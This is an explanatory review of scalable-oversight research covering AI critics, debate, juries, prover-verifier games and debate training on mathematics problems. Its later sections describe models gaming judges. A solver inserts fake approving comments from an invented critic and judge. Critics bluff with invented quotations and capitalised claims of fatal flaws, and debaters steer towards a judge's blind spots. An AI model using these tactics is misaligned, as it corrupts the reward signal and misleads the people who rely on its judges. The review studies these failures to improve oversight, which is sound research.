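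In the other case, the critic correctly reported that a program failed when its input was zero. The gpt-oss judge wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for zero, which was false, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. It could have settled the question by tracing the code with an input of zero, but it did not.

The second condition has weaker support than the first. No human checked the reviewer's labels. In all three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge simply copied the critic. Copying a good critic would raise a judge's accuracy, at least until the critic made a mistake or learned to exploit the judge's trust. Researchers would need to examine the judge's verdicts in the cases where the critic was wrong to tell whether the judge was checking the critic or copying it.

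### Why one critique was nearly enough

The researchers also showed the judges only the answer and the critic's opening assessment. In the successful pairings, the judges gave the same verdict as after the full exchange 94% to 99% of the time, and the difference in macro-F1 was too small to detect. With the larger Qwen models, the short version used about half as many tokens.

This makes sense if the critic's main contribution is a specific fault to look for. Once the critic points out a failing input or a grid cell that breaks the rule, the judge can check it, and more argument adds little. The later speeches also did not reliably correct the critic's mistakes. One critic traced a correct program but left out a step that reduced a counter, and concluded that the program failed. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the faulty trace.

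More text alone did not produce the benefit. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second proposer, which defended its own answer, instead of a critic. Macro-F1 did not change detectably with the larger Qwen models and fell by 5.6 points with the smaller ones. These results cover only the labelling of answers. Critics trained on the judge's verdicts may behave differently, and later speeches may matter more for them.

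### What five pairings can show

The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish the two conditions as a general rule. A measure unrelated to the benefit would rank the three successful pairings above the other two by chance one time in ten, and the researchers considered several measures. The two conditions held or failed together in every pairing, so the comparison cannot show whether each is necessary. The successful pairings were the most capable ones, and every puzzle pairing succeeded, so general ability or the type of task could explain part of the pattern. The judge and critic always came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors.

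The size of the benefit also depends on the judge's instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and construct its own test, which sometimes led it to invent bugs in correct programs. Simpler instructions improved the Qwen3.5-35B judge's performance without a critic, and the critic's benefit halved to 7.3 points. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse. Instead of relying on the general rule, developers can measure the critic and the judge on a small set of their own tasks with known answers.

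### Help that a grader can check

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) counts a passed check as evidence for a claim only if the check had a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model answered. A clarification may help the grader decide what to test next, but it does not count as evidence.

Their example is a model that claims a conference schedule has no conflicts. Suppose the schedule has to meet 100 requirements, and the organiser checks 20 of them at random. If ten are broken, the schedule passes only about 10% of the time. If one is broken, it passes 80% of the time, so a few random checks are likely to miss a rare error. If the model chooses which 20 to show, the schedule can pass every time in either case, even though every entry shown is genuine. The quotations in Jain and colleagues' study have this weakness, because raters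 could trust the wording but the assistant had selected the passages.

Checking can also lead a grader to reject correct work. If the organiser wrongly sees a conflict in 1% of sound entries and rejects the schedule at the first failure, 20 checks will reject a perfect schedule 18% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' guarantees require someone to supply limits on such errors, but the researchers did not measure these limits in people.

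A bare verdict or confidence score from an AI helper gives a grader nothing to check. It can still be useful if the helper has a good record on similar questions, but it doesn't show whether the helper is wrong this time. An explanation gives the grader something to check only where it makes claims that can be tested against the source, and its fluency may discourage the grader from testing them. A failing input for a program is much better, because if the program really fails on it, the program is wrong, regardless of who proposed the test or how well they argued.

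One counterexample can prove an answer wrong, but a critic's failure to find one does not prove the answer right. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, critics endorsed wrong answers more often than they objected to correct ones in every pairing, and 7% to 20% of all answers were errors that the critic had missed. A developer should therefore give more weight to an objection that survives a test than to a critic's agreement. For code, software can run the critic's test, so an invented trace would fail however plausible it looked. An objection to an essay or a research plan rarely comes with such a test, so the grader usually has to judge the argument.

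## Whether debate helps a judge find the truth

The critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments could endorse an answer and often endorsed wrong ones. In a debate, the second model has a reason to object, because it wins only if the judge prefers its side. But each model also has a reason to persuade the judge whether or not its side is right. Irving and colleagues expect the honest side to have the advantage, because a lie should be harder to defend than to refute.

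### The argument for debate

This argument holds only if several things are true. The debaters must know more than the judge and about as much as each other, since a much weaker debater could lose with the right answer. Each must gain only by winning, so that neither benefits from letting the other's errors pass. A false answer must rest on some false claim that the opponent can find. The liar then has to either concede that claim or defend it with another false one, which narrows the dispute. The judge must assess the last and narrowest claim correctly.

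Suppose two debaters disagree about the sum of a million numbers, too many for the judge to add. The honest debater asks the liar for the totals of the first and second halves. If the liar's overall total is wrong, either the two halves don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too, and the honest debater disputes a wrong half. After 20 such steps, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up.

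If all this holds, honesty is the best way to win a debate, so training models to win also trains them to tell the truth. After training, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, a judge with modest computing time can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class of problems that need limited memory but possibly enormous amounts of time. If one model argues unopposed, the same judge can settle only problems whose answers have short proofs.

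Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* dropped this rule, which could make an honest debater lose the debate over one slip.

Some developers' safety plans may come to depend on this argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI research agent will not sabotage its work. The case rests on four claims: the agent has become good at debate, this skill makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and its users can tolerate some errors. The second claim fails if persuasive lies win debates.

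### Errors that neither debater can locate

Barnes and Christiano tested debate on people, mostly with physics questions that have simple but counterintuitive answers (*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, 2020). One debater defended the correct answer honestly and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers were looking for either a set of rules that worked or a dishonest strategy that reliably won. Barnes described such a strategy, the obfuscated argument, in *Debate update* (2020).

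In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater gives a long argument that contains an error, without knowing where the error is. Suppose the argument has a hundred steps and each one looks 99% likely to be right. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false, but if it has to challenge one step, it has only a one in a hundred chance of picking the faulty one. The judge can't reject every long argument, because some true conclusions need them. In Irving and colleagues' original approach, a debater's failure to refute an argument counted as good evidence for it, and obfuscated arguments make that evidence unreliable.

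Honest debaters can also run out of computing power. In the example of the sum, the honest debater has to know every subtotal it might need to dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the 2018 framework may require the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. They designed rules under which the honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. This helps if the honest debater has a procedure to follow, but not if it knows a conclusion is false but can't find the faulty step.

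*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by the same researchers, addresses that case. A prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator estimates how likely each is to be true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the error. In the hundred-step example, it can give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being sound, which is too low to establish the conclusion. A prover that doesn't know where the error is can't offer better estimates.

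But an honest prover with a sound hundred-step argument could also end up with 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore need a stability condition to guarantee that honesty can win. Roughly, the honest side must have an argument whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its parts. With such an argument, it needs about as much computing power as its opponent to win. Nobody has shown how many important questions have arguments like this.

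### Judges with predictable blind spots

Even if the honest debater finds the error, the judge still has to recognise it. *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots among the reasons people may fail to do so. Random mistakes by the judge would mostly add noise to training, but a debater can learn to exploit consistent ones.

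According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, a problem they call judge hacking. They argue that it isn't enough for judges to be right on average, because a debater can steer the debate towards the claims judges get wrong.

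For example, suppose a judge gets 1% of small claims wrong. If the debate ends on a random claim, the verdict is wrong 1% of the time. But if a dishonest debater knows the judge's weaknesses and can choose among 200 claims to end on, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one that the judge will get wrong.

Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries as a defence. If five judges each misjudge 1% of claims independently, the majority is wrong about one claim in 100,000, and the chance that any of the 200 endings works falls to 0.2%. But juries, like panels of AI judges, protect less if their members make the same mistakes.

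Another approach is to change the debate itself. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats a debate as a tree of questions with human judgments at its ends. Designers can then choose whether to allow counterarguments, when to consult a person and how to train the judges. According to the post, this is only a partial remedy.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured how far rhetoric moves human judges. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical device: a strong early framing, logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or extra length. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2)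 towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant.

This experiment left out debate's main defence against rhetoric, the opponent's rebuttal. The researchers added a device to one side's speeches without changing the other side's, so the opponent never pointed out the new fallacy or jargon. They also kept only debates in which the device had swayed at least one of six AI judges and put none of them off. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of unanswered rhetoric in debates where it had already swayed at least one judge. The extra-length versions also included an additional reason, so their effect isn't purely one of style.

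A rebuttal might have helped the judges. The 88 participants who correctly identified which side had used a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, though they may have noticed the device because they already doubted the argument. Judges were also more accurate when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). However, each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so differences between the stories could explain this gap.

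### Persuasive debaters and hidden passages

In early experiments with people, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not make judges more accurate on questions from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* allowed longer exchanges and let debaters read a story that the judge couldn't. Judges were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies.

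The judges also made mistakes for different reasons in debates and consultancies. In debates between people, 46% of the errors came from mistakes by the honest debater, which a more skilled debater should avoid. In consultancies, 52% came from the consultant obscuring relevant evidence, which a more skilled consultant should be better at. This suggests that persuasive skill helps the judge in a debate but harms them in a consultancy.

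Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested the first half of this prediction in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). AI debaters read science-fiction stories from QuALITY and argued for different answers to a question, while judges saw only the arguments. The researchers made some debaters more persuasive without changing their weights, for example by having a debater write 16 arguments and submit the one a second model rated most likely to convince.

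They measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer, and converted win rates to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Each debater has one rating for arguing correct answers and another for arguing wrong ones. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the chance that the judge picks the correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(R_correct − R_wrong)/400)

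If a debater's rating is 50 points higher on the correct side than on the wrong side, the judge is right 57% of the time. A better way of choosing arguments might add 200 points on the correct side and 100 on the wrong side. The difference would then grow to 150 points and the judge would be right 70% of the time, even though the debater would also argue the wrong side more persuasively. If both ratings rise by the same amount, accuracy doesn't change. So to find out whether persuasive skill helps the judge, researchers have to measure it separately on each side.

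In Khan and colleagues' experiment, persuasiveness rose more on the correct side, and judges became more accurate. AI judges reached 76% accuracy with debate, compared with 48% when they had neither the story nor a debate. For human judges, accuracy was 88% with debate and 60% without either.

The design gave the honest debater an advantage that it may not have in other settings. Software checked quotations against the story and showed the judge which ones were genuine. A debater with the wrong answer could quote misleadingly, but it couldn't pass off an invented quotation as verified. A more skilled honest debater was better at finding the decisive sentence in the story, but a dispute about a mathematical argument or a research plan may have no such sentence to find.

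Judges who couldn't see the story could also learn a lot from any genuine quotation. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges both on hidden passages and on tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. It also beat having the judge answer alone when passages were hidden, but the results of that comparison were mixed when they weren't. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. A weak judge may not follow the arguments, while an equally capable one has little to gain from them, as Elasky and colleagues found with critics.

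### People who start with the wrong belief

People judging a debate about a story they can't see have no opinion about it beforehand, unlike people judging a medical or political claim. Two studies asked people for their judgement before and after debates on factual claims.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. In each session, a participant judged one claim, questioned one or two GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, and judged the claim again. The advisers could cite reference sources. When there was only one adviser, it argued for the correct answer about half the time.

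Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and synthetic embryos. About half of their participants started with a false general belief, for instance that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, giving three short speeches for each.

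| Human judges | Accuracy before → after debate | Accuracy before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate had a clear advantage over consultancy for judges with mainstream views, mainly because they switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptics, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

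Their results also show how much each method would reward a policy for arguing for the correct answer. Their figures imply that judges sided with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, so a policy trained on these verdicts would gain 21 percentage points of approval by arguing for the correct answer. In debate, the correct side won 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, so the gain would be 40 points, almost twice as large.

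On accuracy alone, consultancy would still beat debate if the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time and judges kept trusting it as much. The readers in Si and colleagues' study faced the same trade-off with ChatGPT's explanations.

Carro and colleagues' result is less decisive than the size of the improvement suggests. The 507 participants were split across five versions of the experiment, and the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from only about 90 of them. These people began below chance, so some of the rise could come from guessers guessing again, since they would be right half the time. After the debate they did only slightly better than chance. Consultancy judges ended at 48.8%, and with groups this small, the difference from 57.6% could easily be random. Rahman and colleagues' study is better evidence that debate beats consultancy for people, because its sample was larger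 and its groups had almost equal starting points.

In another version, Carro and colleagues asked after the debate about a related claim instead of the one debated. Accuracy was 58.4%, which they see as a sign that the benefit carries over to related claims. But this figure isn't reliably different from chance either.

### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave these debates to AI judges, with mixed results.

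| AI judge, given no particular belief | Accuracy before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, the smallest judge in the table, ended up no more accurate than chance. Most of these judges had probably been trained on the facts, so an opponent could add little, but a good argument for the false statement could still mislead them. These results don't contradict Khan and colleagues, whose judges had no way of knowing what was in the story.

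To imitate people with false beliefs, the researchers told some judges to hold one. Debate reinforced whichever belief Claude Sonnet 4 was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with true beliefs and fell from 13% to 8% with false ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected some false beliefs, and its accuracy with them rose from 4% to 20%. The researchers also told these judges to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons, so a judge that kept its belief may have been playing its part rather than failing to see the better argument.

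Rahman and colleagues had more success with AI judges that imitated particular people. These reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without a persona and 70.1% for people. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges with assigned beliefs did only about as well as people. AI judges can benefit from some debates, but a developer would have to test each judge on the kind of question it will judge.

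### Juries

Carro and colleagues' data also provide an early test of the jury proposal. When they combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate, weighting each vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result for people in the study. Letting people discuss the debate before a final verdict did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

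Voting produced no significant gain for AI judges, and juries of seven were no better than juries of three. Similarly, the best three-judge jury in *SLMJury* (2026) was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge.

Discussion among copies of one model could lead judges away from the correct answer. Carro and colleagues put several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a jury, gave some a true belief and others a false one, and let them discuss the debate. On juries of three, a minority judge with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while one with the wrong answer adopted the correct one 17.7% of the time. On juries of seven, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%. The minority judges with the correct answer switched more often even though they had started out more confident.

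When the juries mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed. On juries of seven, 11.1% of minority judges abandoned a correct answer and 27.8% abandoned a wrong one. The difference between uniform and mixed juries was clear for juries of seven but could be due to chance for juries of three. The researchers changed models and personas together, so it isn't clear which change helped.

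Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive among identical judges, or that judges with a false belief commit to it more strongly. Requiring consensus made the problem worse, lowering the accuracy of three-judge juries of identical models from 49.0% to 44.0%. A developer who uses copies of one model as judges should count their votes before they deliberate.

### Winning with the weaker argument

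A judge may also reward an argument that isn't the better one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, compared how persuasive arguments were with how highly their quality was rated, using 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions. They asked four models for their views several times, in different words, and kept the questions each model answered consistently. Each model then argued both for and against its own view, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge.

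All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. But when GPT-5-chat compared single arguments from the same model, without knowing which view the model held, it more often found the arguments against that view clearer and more relevant. The models also tended to give more evidence and examples when they argued against their own view.

The debate results seem to support the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie less strongly than the researchers suggest. Haiku picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever model argued for it, so it was judging the positions more than how well they were argued. If Haiku and the debaters had learned similar moral views in training, a model that defended its own view was usually also defending the judge's. This could explain why debate success and argument quality diverged, as could the use of different models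 to judge them. Since the questions had no correct answers, the experiment can't show whether the winning side or the better-rated arguments were closer to the truth.

The same study found a problem for debates in which models choose their own answers, as they do in Irving and colleagues' version. When the researchers described a judge who was likely to disagree with a model's view, the model often chose to argue the judge's side. If both debaters do this, they give the same answer, and nobody challenges the judge when the judge is wrong. Assigning the sides prevents this, but it forces one debater to argue for an answer it may have good reason to reject.

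### Letting the models settle it

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, removed the contest. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. After each exchange, each model may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and a weaker judge then reads the discussion and answers the question.

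The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models had been right at first. These are the average accuracies of two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B:

| What the judge read | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Separate advice from both models | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
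| A debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| A collaborative discussion | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Because one of the two models was always right, a judge picking between them at random would score 50%. Debate did no better, so the arguments seem to have given these judges no useful information overall. Collaboration did better, but trusting the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, collaboration was also worse than separate advice. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 were the only pair that reached the right answer more often together than the better of the two had alone.

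The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer almost every time, even when that answer was wrong. Jiang and colleagues call such a false consensus an agreement trap. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than collaboration, presumably because those judges could follow the arguments and learn from the models' disagreements.

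Collaboration leaves the decision to the models, so they don't need to persuade a weak judge. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honest, and they didn't use the method for training. If a judge accepts whatever two models agree on, models trained on its verdicts could earn full reward by agreeing on any answer. A zero-sum debate removes that incentive, because one model can gain only when the other loses.

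## What debaters learn when they are trained to win

Most of the debates described so far were between models that had not been trained to debate. When developers use the judge's verdict as a reward, both sides learn whatever wins, which could be finding decisive evidence or exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Supporters of debate expect evidence to win more often, because an opponent can expose a trick. Only a few experiments have tested this by training the debaters.

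### Debaters that learned to quote

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported an early positive result in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small, now obsolete model, to debate questions about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which they fine-tuned on human verdicts because the standard version sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

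At each turn the debater wrote two alternative speeches for the same side. The researchers continued the debate from both, and each speech earned the average confidence that the judge ended up with in that side. They then trained the debater with a version of DPO that takes the size of the difference into account. If two speeches earn r_A and r_B, the model should prefer A with probability

σ(γ × (r_A − r_B))

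with γ set to 7 for debate. If the judge ends up 60% confident after one speech and 50% after the other, the target is σ(0.7), or 67%, so a slightly better speech gets only a mild preference. The reward did not depend on which answer was correct.

Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this training. The researchers also trained a consultant. The judge sided with it 50% of the time after training, up from 36% before, but became no more accurate.

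Training led the debater to quote 96% more words from the story and the consultant to quote 70% fewer, although the consultant's drop was barely significant. In the trained consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from its first. The debater's skill carried over to another judge. Across stages of training, the debaters' win rates with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so some of what they learned probably worked only on the judge they were trained with.

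Rebuttal seems to have contributed little, although Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on it. Arnesen and colleagues compared four ways of presenting the arguments, averaging over all stages of training:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
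| A debate | 77% |

The consultants never saw each other's speeches, so at most the last 2 points could have come from rebuttal. Judges were also just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply. Most of the benefit came from seeing a case for both answers. The task also suited debaters who quote, because the judge could learn about the story only from what the debaters chose to show.

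### A checker that trains on persuasive errors

The judge in that experiment was not retrained to correct its mistakes. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained theirs in every round. Their experiment is also two years old and used models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics with known answers.

The researchers trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions that would convince a smaller model, the verifier. The prover earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its sneaky role. Before each round of prover training, the researchers used the answer key to train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, including those the sneaky prover had written in earlier rounds.

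A solution that fit the prover's role always had to get a higher reward than one that didn't, and among solutions that fit, the more convincing one had to get more. One rule that meets both conditions gives a reward of 1 plus the verifier's score to a solution that fits and 0 to any other. A helpful prover then gets 1.2 for a correct solution that the verifier scores at 0.2 and 0 for a wrong one scored at 0.9, whereas an ordinary judge would have given it 0.2 and 0.9.

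Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People with limited time also judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, but the sneaky prover's less accurately. Learning to convince a small model therefore made the prover better at convincing people in both roles. GPT-4 also rated the sneaky prover's errors as increasingly subtle.

Kirchner and colleagues trained one prover only on correctness. It solved more problems than provers that wrote clearer solutions, but people with limited time had trouble checking its work. The researchers call the loss of accuracy that comes with clearer solutions a legibility tax.

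The method needs an answer key to train both models, so it cannot directly supervise tasks where nobody knows the answer. It could still help if a verifier trained on known answers stays reliable on other questions, but the researchers left that to future work.

### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind trained both sides of a debate without an answer key. The model they trained was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the problems resembled those of a well-known American mathematics competition for schools. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed unchanged during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model began slightly below that level but soon passed it, so for most of the training the judge was supervising a stronger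 model.

The same policy acts as both solver and critic. The solver writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and the critic reads it and writes a critique. The policy can reason privately before writing in either role. The judge then reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge does this eight times. The solver's reward, r, is the share of verdicts that accept the answer, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts accept the answer, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic also loses reward if its critique exceeds a word limit, which was 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run.

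The baseline had no critic, so the solver only had to convince the judge. In another comparison, the researchers rewarded the solver according to the answer key, which gives a rough ceiling on what training could achieve. Otherwise, they used the key only to measure results.

They measured the judge's performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge accepts, FN the correct answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects and FP the wrong answers it accepts. Then

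MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. The researchers count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. Its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0.61. After some training, the solver still gets 70 right, but the judge now accepts 68 of those and 24 of the wrong ones. The solver's reward, which is the share of answers accepted, rises from 0.72 to 0.92. The judge's accuracy falls only from 84% to 74%, since most answers are correct, but its MCC drops to 0.29.

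### How much accuracy the critic added

Without a critic, reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak. These are the peak accuracies on problems not used in training:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge with a critic | 74.7% |
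| The answer key | 77.3% |

The researchers report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 = 0.45

The gain is therefore about 2 percentage points out of a possible 5. The share of the gap closed is less certain than the gain itself, because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were at the bottom of its 95% interval, 75.9%, the same gain would close about two-thirds of the gap. The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the baseline's, but acknowledges that this is too confident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

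In practice, stable accuracy matters more than high peak accuracy. Finding the peak requires an answer key, and a developer who has one doesn't need an AI judge. Without a key, the developer may keep training long after accuracy has started to fall.

However, some of that stability might come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter in the debate runs to keep them stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A policy that changes more slowly should take longer to find the judge's weaknesses, so a baseline with the same slow learning rate would have been a fairer comparison. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because debate also reached a higher peak. When the researchers matched solvers and critics from neighbouring stages of training, neither role improved consistently after about 40% of the run, so both had apparently settled.

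### What the solver and critic learned

Without a critic, the solver learned to add comments to its solutions, written as if by the judge or the missing critic, that approved the work. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

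In one example, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile, and the solver has to count the possible orders of typing after lunch. The solver assumes that the last letter to arrive is always typed first after lunch, but that letter could have been typed in the morning or arrive later in the afternoon. After reaching the wrong total, the solver invents a critic who finds no flaws and a judge who finds the reasoning easy to follow. The real judge repeats the reasoning and accepts the answer.

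With a critic present, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the other tricks. The critic often pointed out steps that the solver had actually skipped, but it also complained about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. These complaints sometimes won it a few of the eight verdicts, but rarely most of them.

Some critiques worked as intended. On one problem, the solver found a lower limit for a quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic explained in under 100 words that, at that value, an equation in the solution no longer had the three positive roots it needed. The judge checked this and rejected the answer. On another problem, the solution was correct, but the critic objected to how it handled a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and accepted the answer.

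The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and to report only errors that changed the answer. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Critics told to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same way. Training had overridden the instructions because a critic received almost no reward for confirming a correct answer.

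Rewards could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, it obeyed at first and once wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. Training with the usual rewards then brought it to a similar peak accuracy, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was probably an easier way to win than defending a deliberate error. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test, because a model may give up an instruction more readily than a goal it acquired in training.

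### The price of a word limit

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to favour longer text, and the critic had learned to exploit this. If a judge rejects nearly every answer, correct and wrong solutions receive about the same reward, so the solver has little to learn from.

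The critic also has a structural advantage because it sees the finished solution and can attack its weakest point, while the solver has to prepare for every possible objection. The researchers think that a critic trained this way will hack the judge unless something restrains it.

All three word limits prevented the collapse and gave similar results. But a subtle error in a long proof can take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit that prevents padding may also cut off an objection the judge needs. The limits also didn't remove the rhetoric. In a post accompanying *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers describe critics that used bold type and capitals and insisted that a solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

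They accept some of this in principle. After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first response and discard the critic, so a dishonest critic would do no direct harm. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who makes the best available case whatever the facts. This is reasonable as long as honest critiques of wrong solutions work better than dishonest critiques of correct ones. If tricks worked about equally well against correct and wrong solutions, the solver would gain little by being right.

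The judge's ability affects how well tricks work. The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then mostly bluffed, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Even so, the judge's MCC held up better with the critic than without one.

Letting the solver reply further improved the weakened judge's MCC and brought the solver's accuracy close to the level it had reached with the normal judge and no reply. Although the replies contained capitals, bold type and accusations against the critic, they still seem to have turned the judge's attention back to the mathematics. Replies brought no benefit with the normal judge, because its performance was already holding up.

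### Why convincing the judge of the truth was slow

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training, so the researchers tested whether it could learn more. They used a fixed set of solutions and the answer key to train two versions of the critic. They rewarded one for correctly saying whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this well. They rewarded the other when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions and refute wrong ones, and it improved only slowly.

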